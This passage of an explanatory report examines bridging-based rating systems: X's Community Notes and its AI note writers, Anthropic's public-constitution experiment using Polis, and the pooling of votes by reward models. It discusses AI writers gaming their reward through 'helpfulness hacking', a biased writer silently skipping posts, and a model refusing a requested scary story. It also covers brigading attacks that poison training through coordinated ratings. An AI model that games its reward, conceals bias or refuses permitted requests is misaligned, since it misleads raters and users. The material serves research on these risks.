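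To judge quality, he used the ratings from X's population sampling, which he had kept out of the replay.

| Notes | Number | Sampled votes that were "helpful" |
|---|---|---|
| Published by both | 69,074 | 92.0% |
| Published only by X | 22,596 | 86.5% |
| Published only by the precedent rule | 35,945 | 85.8% |
| All notes published by X | 91,670 | 90.8% |

The added notes are about as good as the ones that only X published, but somewhat worse than X's notes overall, partly because the rule adds them early. About a third would no longer have qualified two weeks after they were written, when X fixes a note's status. If the rule waited until then, it would add 22,351 notes with a "helpful" share of 91.0%, but it would no longer save time. These grades cover only notes with at least three sampled ratings, and they measure whether contributors found a note helpful, not whether it was true.

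A simpler change than Laprevotte's rule might work just as well. X already runs a second model for notes with few ratings. When Laprevotte loosened his own version of that model, the notes that only the loosened model added scored about two percentage points higher than those that only his rule added. A replay also can't show how people would have reacted to the extra notes. Chuai and colleagues' results suggest that many of these notes would have drawn hostile ratings once they were public.

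The precedent rule mostly adds notes that too few people had rated, and helps much less with notes that divide raters. In the typical added note, only 6.4% of ratings were "not helpful", compared with 15.0% for notes that X published but that did not pass the rule. The Los Angeles corrections failed despite having plenty of ratings. To pass the precedent rule, each would have had to beat five published notes that had drawn at least as much opposition from the side that rejected it.

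## AI note writers trained on bridged ratings

X now uses past Community Notes ratings to train an AI system that writes new notes. The system can learn from millions of ratings which corrections people on both sides accept, and it can draft one before any volunteer notices the post. But X is training the system to do well on the same test that determines whether its notes appear.

### Predicting each side's ratings

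Developers often build a reward model by having a small group of people compare pairs of answers. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback (RLCF), which instead uses ratings from the whole Community Notes community. The reward model predicts how various types of rater would judge a draft note, and the system combines these predictions into an expected helpfulness score. Training then makes the language model more likely to write drafts with high expected scores.

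Suppose 80% of raters lean left, 20% lean right, and both groups are equally far from the middle of the viewpoint scale. The reward model predicts the share of each group that would approve each of two drafts of the same correction. If we ignore penalties, a draft's expected helpfulness score is the midpoint of the two groups' approval rates minus X's baseline of 0.34.

| Draft | Left approval | Right approval | Approval among all raters | Expected helpfulness score |
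|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scornful | 95% | 45% | 85% | 0.36 |
| Neutral | 85% | 75% | 83% | 0.46 |

Training on overall approval would favour the scornful draft, while RLCF would favour the neutral one.

A simpler reward model could predict the final score directly. Li and colleagues prefer to predict ratings by type of rater because this preserves the range of opinion in the community, which a single score would not. The scoring formula suggests another reason. A note approved by 85% of raters on each side scores about 0.27 after ten ratings and 0.49 after 200, because X's penalty pulls down notes with few ratings. A model trained on final scores would therefore partly learn which posts attract raters. Ratings also provide more training data, since there are many more ratings than notes.

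### A reputation system for machines

X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025 through its AI Note Writer API, which lets anyone run a program that proposes notes. Contributors rate these notes alongside human ones, and X labels the AI-generated ones on the rating form.

Miller and colleagues explain that X checks a program's 50 most recent trial notes before contributors see any of its notes. At least 95% must have working links, and software that detects harassment and abuse must clear at least 98%. X also scores the notes with ClaimOpinion, a small model trained on past ratings and outcomes to predict whether a note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the bottom fifth of published notes, and at most 30% may score below the bottom twentieth. X doesn't check at this stage whether the notes are true or whether the linked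 pages support them. Of the 65 accounts that started the process, only five failed the ClaimOpinion check. Another 28 never submitted enough trial notes or never used the access they had earned.

After that, the number of notes a writer can submit each day depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (published notes − notes labelled "not helpful") / all notes

X calculates this over the last 14 days, leaving out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, and over the writer's last 100 notes. It uses the higher figure.

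| Hit rate | Most notes per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

Other rules limit sudden growth and cut a writer to two notes a day if eight of its last ten verdicts were "not helpful". Few people would do well under this system. X publishes 10.4% of human notes and labels 9.0% "not helpful", excluding the same little-rated notes. The difference is a hit rate of 1.4%, which would earn an AI writer the usual minimum of five notes a day.

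The quota also rewards writers for avoiding contentious subjects. A writer with 7% of its notes published, about the rate for notes on the 2024 US election, could submit at most 29 a day, while one with 39% published, the rate for notes on scams, could submit 500. Those rates include notes with few ratings, which the quota calculation mostly excludes, so the real difference may be smaller.

### What X built

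The largest user of the interface is X's own Community Writer, built by the Community Notes team at SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. It is subject to the same admission checks, quotas and scoring as outside writers.

The Community Writer first predicts which posts are likely to get a published note. The general-purpose Grok 4.20 and CN Grok, a version with extra training on Community Notes data, then research these posts and write up to three drafts each. ClaimOpinion picks the best draft from each model. Other models reject drafts that raters are predicted to dislike, that repeat recent mistakes, or whose sources don't match the images in the post.

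Most drafts never reach a rater. Over four weeks in June 2026, the largest feed of candidate posts contained 682,889 posts. The Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787 of them and submitted notes on 8,981. X published notes on 946.

After a note is submitted, another model checks its incoming ratings every minute and deletes the note if it seems unlikely to pass. The prediction is based on how many left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters have approved or rejected the note, and the model can delete a note after only three ratings if its confidence is high enough.

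Miller and colleagues report that from 2 to 29 June the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published ones, and received 22% of all ratings. It therefore received about a quarter as many ratings per published note as other writers, partly because deleted notes stop collecting ratings. Its notes accounted for 55% of all views of published notes. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, it was first 60% of the time, not counting deleted notes.

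The deployed system resembles RLCF, and three of Miller's team also worked on the RLCF proposal, but Miller and colleagues don't say the system uses it. They say CN Grok learned from "what people previously found helpful", and a second customised Grok model learned to predict whether a note would be published. They do not describe a reward model that simulates different types of rater, or an expected helpfulness score used as a reward. The deletion model does separate raters by viewpoint, but it uses real ratings of a finished note. Bridged ratings therefore guide the Community Writer, but it is unclear whether X trained it the way Li and colleagues proposed.

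### How raters judged AI notes

*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) is an evaluation for the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes European-style rules on content moderation. Between September 2025 and March 2026, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes. X published 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. AI notes took 304 ratings per published note, including ratings of unpublished AI notes, compared with 908 for human notes.

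Purnell also calculated success rates among notes that received a verdict: 88.8% for AI and 68.5% for humans. These rates exclude notes that too few people rated and notes that divided the two sides. Only about a fifth of the AI notes received a verdict, so the 88.8% covers a small and probably uncontroversial share of them.

AI writers also work from lists of posts that users have flagged, while people can write about anything, so part of the AI writers' advantage may come from the choice of posts. Li and Bakker (2026) avoided this problem in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* by comparing notes on the same posts. They ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on those posts. The study used 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. X published 18% of the human notes and 13% of the AI notes. The human figure is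 twice the average in Purnell's data, which suggests that the flagged posts were easier to correct.

However, the AI notes were at a disadvantage. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first, and the median human note had 51 ratings to the AI note's 22. Li and Bakker therefore compared individual ratings on X's scale from 0 to 1. Raters in the middle of the viewpoint scale rated AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones. The table shows what their statistical model implies for other raters, with negative viewpoint scores on the left.

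| Rater's viewpoint score | Human note | AI note | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.85 | +0.10 |
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.89 | +0.10 |
| +0.5 | 0.73 | 0.75 | +0.01 |
| +1 | 0.60 | 0.42 | −0.17 |

Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes did better than human notes with raters across the political spectrum. The averages for left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters support this, but the advantage almost disappears among right-leaning raters, and the model predicts that the most right-leaning raters prefer human notes. The model is a simple curve, so this prediction is less reliable than those for moderate raters. Still, an advantage that comes mainly from the left and centre helps less in a bridging system than the average suggests.

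A second test reran X's scoring algorithm using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes averaged a slightly higher score than human notes (0.21 versus 0.18), but the difference in how many would be published was not statistically significant.

Both tests show little about the effect of training on bridged ratings. Li and Bakker's writer used Grok for research and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini for writing, and neither model was specially trained. They instructed it to find sources from across the political spectrum and used ClaimOpinion to screen the results. Careful instructions may therefore account for much of what AI writers can do. Miller and colleagues did not run a controlled comparison of CN Grok with an ordinary model.

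### Persuasive notes and bland notes

Li and colleagues warn that an AI writer trained to raise its helpfulness score may learn to sound neutral and well sourced without being accurate, which they call "helpfulness hacking". Whether this works depends on how many raters check the sources. Suppose 80% of raters on each side would approve a cautious, accurate draft. Suppose also that a more confident draft makes a claim its source doesn't support, and that it would win approval from 95% of raters who don't open the link and none of those who do. If 10% of raters on each side open the link, the confident draft gets 85.5% approval and beats the accurate one. It would lose only if more than about 16% opened it.

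In the field test, AI notes did better on tone and sources than on correctness. Raters can give reasons for their ratings. When they criticised a note, they called AI notes argumentative or biased less often than human ones (15% against 22%), but called them incorrect about equally often (24% against 23%). AI notes received fewer critical ratings overall. Because these three evaluations judge notes mainly by ratings, they can miss errors that raters don't notice. A better test would have experts check a sample of published AI notes, as Allen and colleagues did with vaccine notes before X admitted AI writers.

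AI writers tend to deny claims too readily, which makes such errors more likely. Young reports in *World's First AI Community Note* that an early writer "loves to say that something didn't happen" after seeing only a small sample of the evidence. The Community Writer guards against some of these errors. For example, if a note says a post uses an old photo, one of the system's models compares screenshots of the post and the source and requires an exact match.

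The most distinctive complaint about AI notes in the field test was that they weren't needed. Raters gave this reason in 37% of their criticisms of AI notes, compared with 26% for human notes, often because the writer had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

Li and colleagues also expect a writer that only maximises its predicted score to settle into a "bland" style that offends nobody. They suggest also rewarding unusual approaches. Miller and colleagues don't mention such a reward, and several parts of the Community Writer favour what has worked before. One model compares each draft with the last 100 published notes and the last 100 failures, although it is supposed to reject only specific, repeated mistakes.

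Some uniformity does little harm in a correction, which needs to be clear rather than original. But uniformity could weaken bridging, because X works out raters' viewpoints from the notes they disagree about. If most notes are written to please everyone, new raters' ratings will reveal less about their viewpoints.

### Fewer people to rate the notes

Ratings are scarce because software can write far more notes than volunteers can judge. So far the Community Writer seems to use them efficiently. In June 2026, 29% of the ratings on its notes went to notes that X published, compared with 17% for the most successful human writers.

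The longer-term risk is that people lose interest in contributing. Human contributors have to rate notes before they can write their own, so some people rate because they want to write. If AI has usually written a note first, fewer newcomers may bother to do either. Miller and colleagues are more optimistic. Among posts with a published note, 42% had only AI notes, which they take as a sign that people were satisfied and saw no need to write another. But some volunteers may have given up competing with AI, and on other posts nobody would have written a note anyway.

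Participation was falling before AI writers arrived. Indicator found that 67% of people who wrote their first note in January 2024 wrote another within four months, compared with 54% of those who started in February 2025. According to Purnell, people then wrote a fairly steady total of about 60,000 to 70,000 notes a month from September 2025 to February 2026. AI writers hadn't driven people away by then, but they wrote only about a tenth of notes in February, far less than in June.

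### Attacking a writer through its ratings

Training AI note writers on ratings allows brigading to affect future notes as well as the post it targets. If Telegram users vote an accurate note out of view and X then trains a model on the outcome, the note becomes an example of what not to write. The model may then avoid the subject or soften its later corrections.

Hostile ratings can also affect the Community Writer long before any retraining. Its deletion model can withdraw a note after three ratings, and X has published the model's code, so an attacker could work out which ratings are most likely to trigger a deletion. A deleted note can't recover when other raters arrive, although the writer may try again later. The system also adds the deleted note to the recent failures it uses to screen new drafts.

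Deleted notes still count in an AI writer's hit rate, so attackers can reduce how many notes it can submit. If X has published 20 of a writer's last 100 notes and rejected none, the writer can submit 500 notes a day. If attackers keep five of those 20 from being published, its hit rate falls to 15% and its daily limit falls to 200. An outside writer with one account would be affected most, since the Community Writer uses several accounts.

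Miller and colleagues don't report testing the Community Writer against coordinated raters. X could reduce the risk by training only on notes whose outcome agrees with its random samples of raters, and by waiting for a few sampled ratings before deleting anything. Both changes would require more ratings, though the Community Writer is designed to reduce the number needed.

### The platform as its own largest contributor

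In May 2026, Indicator found that eight AI contributors had written 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of the month. It described the people behind AI notes as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. In October, however, DiResta (2026) reported in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself ran the six AI writers that dominated the system.

X sets the scoring formula and the quotas, and it trains the most productive note writer. X's owner, Elon Musk, promotes some of the false claims that notes are meant to correct. A biased writer could decline to write about certain posts, which few people would notice, instead of publishing false notes that raters might reject.

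X has made such bias easier to detect by publishing the Community Writer's code and prompts, along with the notes and ratings. Outsiders could use these to compare how often it corrects each side. But Miller and colleagues describe CN Grok's training in only a few sentences, and outsiders can learn little from the prompts because the model's behaviour comes mainly from training. X also forbids developers to use its content to train a "foundation or frontier model", which may prevent them from building a rival in the same way.

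DiResta's experience shows the obstacles an outside writer faces. She has studied election rumours for several election cycles, and her bot looks for requests for notes about US elections. Several AI models select posts, draft corrections and check one another's work, and she approves each note before submission. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, so the bot often has to wait for a journalist to repeat what an official has already published. Officials also post explanations on X, but DiResta would have to pay for her bot to access them, while the Community Writer can search all public posts on the site.

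She also found that an accurate, neutrally worded note may still fail, as human and AI corrections of the Los Angeles vote-count rumour did. Training on bridged ratings can improve a note's wording, but when one side rejects the fact itself, a writer can most reliably raise its score by choosing another post.

X responds to these concerns by saying that people still decide which notes appear. Miller and colleagues stress that the interface changes how notes are written but not how X chooses which ones to show. Keith Coleman, who oversees Community Notes, told Indicator that "people clearly value" AI notes, citing the growing number that are published. X publishes an AI note only if human raters on both sides support it, which still limits what a biased or careless AI writer can get published.

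But software increasingly decides what those raters see. In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note and contributors suggest changes. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) quotes X as saying that the system decides whether a new version is a meaningful improvement. The Community Writer likewise discards most of its drafts because it predicts that raters won't like them. Contributors never see the discarded drafts and so can't approve them, though they can write the missing notes themselves.

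## Anthropic's public constitution and the Polis consensus score

Community Notes uses bridging to judge individual corrections. In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used bridging to choose general rules for a chatbot. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules and vote on them, then trained a model on those with the broadest support. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the project and say they believe this was the first language model trained on rules that the public had chosen.

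The project builds on Constitutional AI, a training method Anthropic already used for Claude. Developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, in the form "Choose the response that is more X". An AI grader compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle. Developers then train a reward model on these choices. A single principle can affect the answers that millions of people get, so it is a more valuable target for brigading than the rating of one answer.

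### How Polis scores a statement

The participants voted through Polis, an open-source website for large public consultations. Polis shows each person short statements, mostly written by other participants, and the person chooses "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure". It places people who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map, then divides the map into opinion groups. Community Notes instead uses matrix factorization to give each rater a position on a continuous scale.

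Polis then estimates how likely a random member of each group is to agree with a statement:

agreement in a group = (number who agree + 1) / (number of votes + 2)

The statement's consensus score is the product of these figures across all the groups. The added 1 and 2 pull results based on few votes toward 50%. A group that has not voted on a statement counts as 50%, and one with three votes, all in favour, counts as 80% instead of 100%.

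Suppose one group contains 80% of the voters and another contains 20%, with enough votes for the smoothing not to matter.

| Statement | Agreement in the large group | Agreement in the small group | Plain vote | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.09 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |

Statement A wins the plain vote, but B's consensus score is four times as high. Group sizes don't appear in the formula, so recruiting more people who vote like the large group would not raise A's score.

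### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 people to match the US adult population by age, gender, income and region. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. The researchers supplied another 21 statements at the start as examples, because participants in a pilot without them were often confused about what to write.

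After moderation, 275 statements remained. Polis found two opinion groups, which had 708 and 386 members before the researchers removed invalid participants. The median consensus score was 0.70.

Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and kept the highest-scoring public statements up to that number. The cut-off score was 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85% of each group agrees with it. The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, which left 75 principles. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

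The law paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this process "a kind of rule by the majority", but a large majority was not always enough. With groups of the sizes Polis found, a statement supported by 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one would have 86% support overall, but it would fail because its consensus score would be 0.67.

Among the statements that failed because the groups did not agree on them, one put the common good above individual rights and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. The researchers had written both as examples. With neither in the constitution, the model had no instruction on how to choose between the two values. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve.

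Some statements that passed are so vague that it is hard to imagine anyone objecting, such as those favouring the response with "the most good qualities" or the "most acceptable" one. The peace institute ICIP had warned that ranking by cross-group approval can produce platitudes. Other principles sound harmless but rule out things people may want. One favours the response that is "least scary", and the trained model refused to tell a very scary story when a user asked for one.

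### How the trained model compared

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The Public model used the 75 principles, and the Standard model used the 58 that Anthropic had written. The table gives their scores on tests of general knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K). People also talked to two models at once and picked the better response, and the table gives the results as Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players.

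| Measure | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K, correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The public's rules did not make the model less capable. Huang and colleagues call the difference in harmlessness barely statistically significant. A lead of 22 Elo points means winning about 53% of comparisons.

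The Public model showed less bias than the Standard model in all nine categories of BBQ, a social bias test that asks questions the given information can't settle and checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes. The differences were especially large for disability and physical appearance. The public constitution has a principle about disabled people that Anthropic's lacks, which may explain part of this. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account from October 2023, describes the overall difference in bias as clear but small.

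On a set of opinion-poll questions, the Public model's answers were two to three percentage points less like those of Americans in every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often.

These results don't show whether bridging helped, because nobody trained a third model on the statements that would have won a plain vote. They also don't measure whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and test constitutions, noted that researchers had not yet investigated how closely such models follow individual principles. Anthropic used the same training prompts for both models, which it thinks was probably a mistake because some of the public's principles may have had little to do with those prompts. An attacker who got a principle into the constitution might therefore have changed the model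 very little.

### What kept organised voters out

Huang and colleagues did not test their process against brigading. Its strongest protection was probably the recruitment, because only people recruited through PureSpectrum could vote on the rules, whereas anyone with an account can rate a game on Metacritic. The Telegram channel that asked its 160,000 subscribers to vote down a Community Note could not have sent them to vote on these rules. Anthropic accepted votes only from its sample, while X uses population sampling to check a vote that is open to all contributors.

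Applicants also had to answer two multiple-choice questions about what they had recently read and discussed. Only those who chose generative AI for both could take part, and the other options included the economy, food and TikTok, so the qualifying answer wasn't obvious. The researchers received more spam and off-topic statements in pilots without these questions. The questions select people who have heard of ChatGPT, which makes the sample less representative, and they don't verify that each participant is a separate, genuine person. Someone with many accounts registered with the survey company could still have taken part through some of them.

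Two features of the voting made it harder for a group to concentrate its votes on one statement. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own, which the researchers found reduced duplicates and nonsense. Polis also chose which statements each person saw. If it had spread votes evenly, 50 infiltrators voting 38 times each would have cast only about seven votes on any one of the 275 statements. However, under the instructions, participants could keep voting for as long as they liked, so a determined group could eventually have reached its target.

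Moderation removed far more statements than the consensus score did. The Collective Intelligence Project, working alone with criteria set in advance, cut the 1,127 statements to 275. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant statements, and demands that training could not meet, such as that the AI report crimes. The consensus score then eliminated a little over half of the 275.

Removing duplicates helps defend against brigading because a group could otherwise submit one idea 50 times to give it extra weight in training. But Anthropic was unsure whether it had struck the right balance, since keeping the duplicates would in some sense have reflected majority opinion better. Moderators also make decisions that an open vote would leave to the participants. For example, they rejected a proposal to keep people with criminal records from using AI. Anthropic accepts that reasonable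 people could disagree with such decisions.

The consensus score mattered less because the participants mostly agreed with one another. On the median statement, the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed was 75 percentage points. A plain vote would probably have chosen many of the same principles, which anyone can check using the data Huang and colleagues published. The score would have mattered more if a large group from one side had got through the recruitment process.

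The score gives much less protection against synthetic consensus. Suppose the earlier example has 100 voters, with 20 in the small group, and only two of those 20 support statement A. If an operator adds ten accounts that usually vote like the small group but support A, the group's agreement with A rises from 10% to 40%. A's score becomes 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, the same as B's.

### A veto for any group the software finds

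A hostile group can block a statement more easily than it can promote one. Suppose a third group appears in the example and only 5% of its members agree with B. B's score falls from 0.36 to 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.018, below A's original score. The third group has the same effect on the score whether it has 50 members or 50,000.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a guide from the non-profit behind Polis, explains that one small group united against a statement can deny it a high score even if every other group supports it unanimously. This is meant to stop a couple of large groups from simply getting their way. Like the Community Notes formula, the score treats sincere and organised objections alike.

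The bloc's power depends heavily on whether the software classifies it as a separate group. The table shows how B's score changes if ten people who all reject B join the 100 voters. These scores include the smoothing, so B starts at 0.35 instead of 0.36.

| Where the software puts the ten hostile voters | B's consensus score |
|---|---|
| No hostile voters | 0.35 |
| In the large group | 0.31 |
| In the small group | 0.24 |
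| In a group of their own | 0.03 |

The plain vote for B drops only from 60% to 55% in all three cases. The Computational Democracy Project warns that scores can vary greatly with the choice of groups, and writes on its page *Opinion Group* that there is no one "right way" to detect groups. Whoever runs a consultation can therefore change the result by changing the grouping software's settings, even if nobody is cheating.

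To become a separate group, a bloc has to vote differently from everyone else on many statements, not just on its target. It would also have to approve the rivals of the statements it wanted to remove, because Anthropic took the highest-ranked statements until it had 95 ideas. A group that gave every statement 5% would have lowered all the scores equally and left the ranking unchanged. With a fixed cut-off such as 0.723, however, it could block every statement by voting against them all.

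A bloc hidden inside an existing group can also block statements by withholding agreement. With two groups and a cut-off of 0.723, a statement fails if more than about 28% of either group withholds agreement, even if everyone in the other group agrees. In the smaller of Anthropic's two groups, 28% was roughly 100 people, or about 10% of all participants. It would be hard to place 100 allies in a sample that someone else recruits, but easy to send them to a public website. Polis's score would therefore need much stronger safeguards in an open vote than it did in this experiment.

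A successful veto leaves the model without a rule. For instance, people who believe in a conspiracy theory could block the principle against endorsing conspiracy theories and hope that nothing else in the constitution covered the subject. They wouldn't need to persuade anyone that a chatbot should endorse the theory. Organisers could ignore groups below a minimum size, but then genuine minorities, whom the score is meant to protect, would also lose their veto.

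### Public input in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI ran a similar exercise on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions earlier pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and OpenAI published a fuller study in August 2025. In that study, according to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 recruited people living in 19 countries each reviewed between five and 20 prompts, ranking four possible answers to each and explaining their choices. An AI model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

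Researchers and an AI model turned these disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

OpenAI describes no opinion groups and no score that requires them to agree, although its focus on preferences "shared across the crowd" resembles bridging. It left disagreement among participants for future research. Overall agreement of 80% could hide a serious division. For example, a group with 80% of the participants might agree with the Model Spec 95% of the time while everyone else agreed 20% of the time.

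Brigading this exercise would have been difficult anyway, because OpenAI chose the prompts and recruitment criteria, and its staff made the final decisions. Staff control also lets the company set aside a change that most people want. OpenAI's reason for caution is that people judging single answers may not consider wider risks, such as large-scale political persuasion.

Anthropic has since consulted people without asking them to vote on rules. In December 2025 it invited Claude users to talk to an AI interviewer about their hopes and fears, and nearly 81,000 people in 159 countries took part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* presents the results. In 2026 it also held discussions with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which it hopes might inform Claude's constitution (Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*).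 A participant quoted in Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* said everyone was eager to listen, but it was less clear how to use what they had heard.

The current constitution dates from January 2026. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) list several Claude models among the contributors to *Claude's Constitution* and thank colleagues and outside reviewers. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noticed that two of the 15 outside reviewers were Catholic clergy, and put the document's length at more than 35,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Such a text would be hard to produce with Polis, which scores one sentence at a time and can't measure how well the sentences fit together.

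Organised voters have little to attack in a private discussion, but outsiders also can't check what Anthropic did with the advice. In the 2023 experiment, anyone could look up a statement's score and see whether it had made it into the constitution. Anthropic promises in its safety roadmap, updated in October 2026, to keep the published constitution in line with the one it uses in training, but the roadmap sets no goal for public input.

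## Bridging and reputation for chatbot ratings

Unlike the vote on Anthropic's public constitution, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are open to anyone who uses the chatbot. Bridging and rater reputation could in principle protect these ratings, but bridging needs several people's opinions of the same answer, and reputation needs a way to tell which raters were right. Chatbot companies rarely have either.

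### How a reward model pools votes

A reward model gives each answer a score *r*. Developers usually adjust it until this formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, fits people's recorded choices between pairs of answers as well as possible:

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The formula does not account for who made each choice. If 100 people compare A with B and split evenly, the two scores are equal. If A then gets 25 more votes, its share rises to 60% and its score exceeds B's by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. The result is the same whether a group of 25 people cast those votes or one person did. A model trained to predict thumbs-up votes also pools them regardless of who cast them.

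Training the chatbot on these scores can magnify the lead. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that applies social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions, to AI training. In an idealised case it describes, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If β is 5, a chatbot that was equally likely to give A or B gives A 88% of the time after training, although the group cast only a fifth of the votes.

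With more than two answers and enough data on every pair, the Bradley–Terry model ranks them in the same order as the Borda count, an old voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives. This gives compromise answers some advantage. Suppose 55 people rank answer X first, C second and Y last, while 45 rank C first, Y second and X last. X beats C by 55 to 45, but C wins the Borda count because nobody ranks it last. Enough extra voters can still overcome this advantage: if 36 more people join X's side, X wins.

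In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers already aggregate preferences, but in an opaque and flawed way. They want developers to decide openly whom to ask and how to combine the replies. They warn that a pooled reward model is vulnerable to raters who misreport their preferences and to groups that supply a disproportionate share of the ratings. The properties they recommend considering include false-name-proofness, which means that nobody can gain by using several accounts. The paper sets out an agenda and contains no experiments.

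*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proved that standard methods of fitting a reward model can score answer B above answer A even when everyone prefers A. The proof assumes a simple reward model that scores each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. Because the same few weights must account for every comparison, the weights that best fit most comparisons may reverse one on which everyone agrees. A company that bridged its votes perfectly could therefore still lose the result when it fitted the reward model.

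### One answer, one rater

The main technical obstacle to bridging is that most chatbot answers have a single reader. A note on X can collect dozens of ratings because everyone sees the same text, but a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, and only some users rate it. Even datasets that developers build for training often have only one annotator (a person paid to judge answers) per prompt. These include Anthropic's widely used HH dataset, which has 169,352 comparisons, and PRISM, which was designed to capture diverse opinions and has 27,172.

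With one rating per answer, matrix factorization can't determine whether a thumbs-up reflects the answer's quality or the rater's viewpoint. It can't estimate the viewpoints either, because two chatbot users may never rate the same answer.

Keeping each person's votes together recovers some of the missing information. For example, everyone in one population might be indifferent between formal and casual answers and choose at random, while in another, half always want formal answers and half always want casual ones. If each person makes one comparison, both populations split 50–50. If each makes two, 25% of the indifferent population choose the formal answer both times, compared with 50% of the divided one. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the mix of opinions in a population.

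### Showing the same answers to a panel

The most direct solution is to choose some prompts, generate a fixed set of answers and show them to many people. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* for Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, enough to give some idea of a person's tastes.

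Zhang and colleagues also found that the answers need to differ. In a survey of 15,000 people, respondents varied widely in whether they preferred answers that reflected traditional or secular values, and answers that emphasized security or self-expression. The English answers of 21 language models matched only 41% of those preferences. When a model generated four answers independently, an average of 15% of the sets included one with traditional values. Asking a single model for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Bridging needs this variety because raters reveal their viewpoints only when the answers give them something to disagree about.

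Ten judges are still very few. If five come from each of two camps, and 70% of a camp would approve of an answer, there is a 16% chance that at most two of that camp's five judges will approve of it. A larger panel would reduce the error, but the same budget would cover fewer prompts. Community Alignment's annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour.

Like X's population sampling, a panel prevents attackers from choosing what they rate. A company could still use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to decide which conversations to send to the panel. A brigade could then draw attention to an answer but couldn't vote on it unless some of its members were annotators. Zhang and colleagues checked whether annotators were paying attention and audited their explanations, but they did not test the dataset against coordinated raters.

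### Grouping similar answers

A company could also treat near-identical answers as one item and combine their ratings. This would help because in reward models, as in the Borda count, copies of an answer can change the ranking of the others.

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to B, 65% prefer B to C, and A and C tie. A wins an average of 55% of its comparisons and B wins 52.5%, so A ranks first. If the language model also produces C2, a reworded copy of C, B gets credit for beating the same answer twice. B's average rises to 56.7% and A's falls to 53.3%, so B ranks first. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that weights each answer by how much of the range of possible answers it represents. C and C2 then share one answer's weight, which puts A back in first place.

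Sharing ratings among similar answers works only if the software measures similarity well. Two answers about a medicine may differ by a single digit in the dose. If the software groups them, approval of the safe answer also counts toward the dangerous one. An attacker could exploit this by inserting a false claim into otherwise ordinary text.

### Predicting the missing ratings

Conitzer and colleagues propose training a model to predict how a particular person would rate an answer, from some facts about them. The developer then predicts ratings for an imaginary panel that matches the population and uses an explicit rule to combine them. The proposal to train AI note writers on bridged ratings works similarly.

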